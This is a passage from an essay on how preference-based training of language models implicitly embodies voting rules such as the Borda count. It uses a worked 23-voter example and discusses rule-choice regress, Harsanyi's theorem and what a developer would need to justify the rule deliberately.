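Under all these alternatives, someone still has to decide how disagreement affects what users see. Even if answers were left unranked, as they are under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, a language model would still have to give one of them. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe loss functions in general as implicit aggregation rules. They note that training on preferences can amount to using a particular voting rule, most notably Borda, even when the designers mean to stay neutral.

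If every training method embodies some rule, a critic can't object to a developer merely for having one. But this doesn't support the rule that the developer happens to have. An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. In it, 23 people rank three options:

| Ranking | People |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

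Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. B beats C and C beats A, so the majorities form a cycle. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins. If a developer lets the loss function determine the rule, it may therefore also determine which option wins.

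### Choosing a rule for choosing rules

A harder problem arises if the 23 people in the same example are a panel choosing a voting rule, where A is instant-runoff voting, B is ranked pairs and C is the Borda count. They choose whichever of the three rules they vote by. The panel needs a rule before it can vote on one, and here that rule determines the result.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises a related difficulty. Anyone who uses rules to settle competing claims on an AI system must ask who should decide on the rules as well as what they should be. The report says the best answer probably involves principles that come from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse. People could also disagree about what makes deliberation fair.

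The regress shows that not every procedure for choosing a rule can itself have been chosen. This does not favor the default, because a developer who keeps it has not answered the question of who should decide either. Other institutions face the same regress. A country can accept an election law without first voting on how to vote on it, because people can examine the reasons for the law and have a way to change it.

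*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) similarly argues that uncertainty about which norms are right, and about how to choose between them, leaves a gap that political justification has to fill. The paper distinguishes justifications that appeal to good outcomes from those that appeal to legitimacy, and concludes that neither purely democratic nor purely expert control is sufficient. It proposes combining expert judgement and public participation with institutional safeguards.

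The pluralist argument is more defensible if it requires only that a developer give people reasons they can examine and a way to challenge the rule. The developer can do both without resolving the regress.

### Justifying Borda afterwards

Where a rule came from doesn't determine whether it is any good, so the premise that a by-product has no justification is also mistaken. Drivers have a good reason to keep to the same side of the road as everyone else, even if nobody remembers how their country settled on that side. A developer who learns that the usual loss function leads to Borda could likewise keep Borda because of Maskin's and Saari's arguments, or because it sometimes protects minorities.

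This reply succeeds against the premise as stated. However, these arguments are about the Borda count with equal weights, and a trained reward model can depart from it when sampling is uneven or features are limited.

The best-known general argument for combining preferences doesn't justify Borda either. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the economist John Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the collective preferences do too. He also assumed that whenever everyone prefers one prospect to another, so does the group. It follows that the group's utility for an outcome must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

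*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

In Harsanyi's theorem, the weights on people's utilities must be the same for every outcome, and Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal across people. The Borda score averages percentiles rather than utilities, so the theorem supports it only where percentiles are a good substitute for utilities, an assumption Borda's defenders already needed.

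### What a deliberate choice would require

To adopt Borda deliberately, a developer would have to specify the rule more fully than the loss function does. In the running example, the winner changes when *z* makes up more than 10% of the pool, so the developer would need to say which answers count as rivals and how much weight each one gets. People would also need to know who the annotators were, and whether the developer was defending Borda as a measure of welfare, as a fair procedure or only as a tolerable default.

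The jury method of Conitzer and colleagues would make the rule explicit. Each juror would rank a fixed list of responses, and the developer would add up the points and train on the combined ranking. Every response on the list would then count once, although near-copies could still distort the result. A jury of ten would need ten times as many rankings per prompt as a single annotator. If the combined ranking kept only the order, it would also treat a one-point lead the same as a large one.

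The developer would also have to explain why Borda should prevail where other rules disagree with it, and say where it should not apply at all. For example, the developer might use it for tone and level of detail but rule out instructions for making a weapon, however many points they received. It could publish a sample of prompts on which Borda and majority comparisons pick different answers, and invite the people affected to object.

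Finally, the developer would have to check the trained language model as well as the votes. Razeghi argues that many judgements relevant to alignment appear only in the responses a model gives in use, and that an audit of a fixed set of responses can miss failures if the model's own responses differ from that set. A developer who had chosen Borda for good reasons could still deploy a model that didn't follow it.

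It is unclear whether any developer has documented a choice like this. Researchers describe Borda as implicit in the usual method, but a company may have examined and defended it since. The closest documented practice is deliberately using majority-voted labels to remove noise. That is a statistical reason for cleaning the data, and it doesn't justify letting the majority prevail over annotators who disagree.
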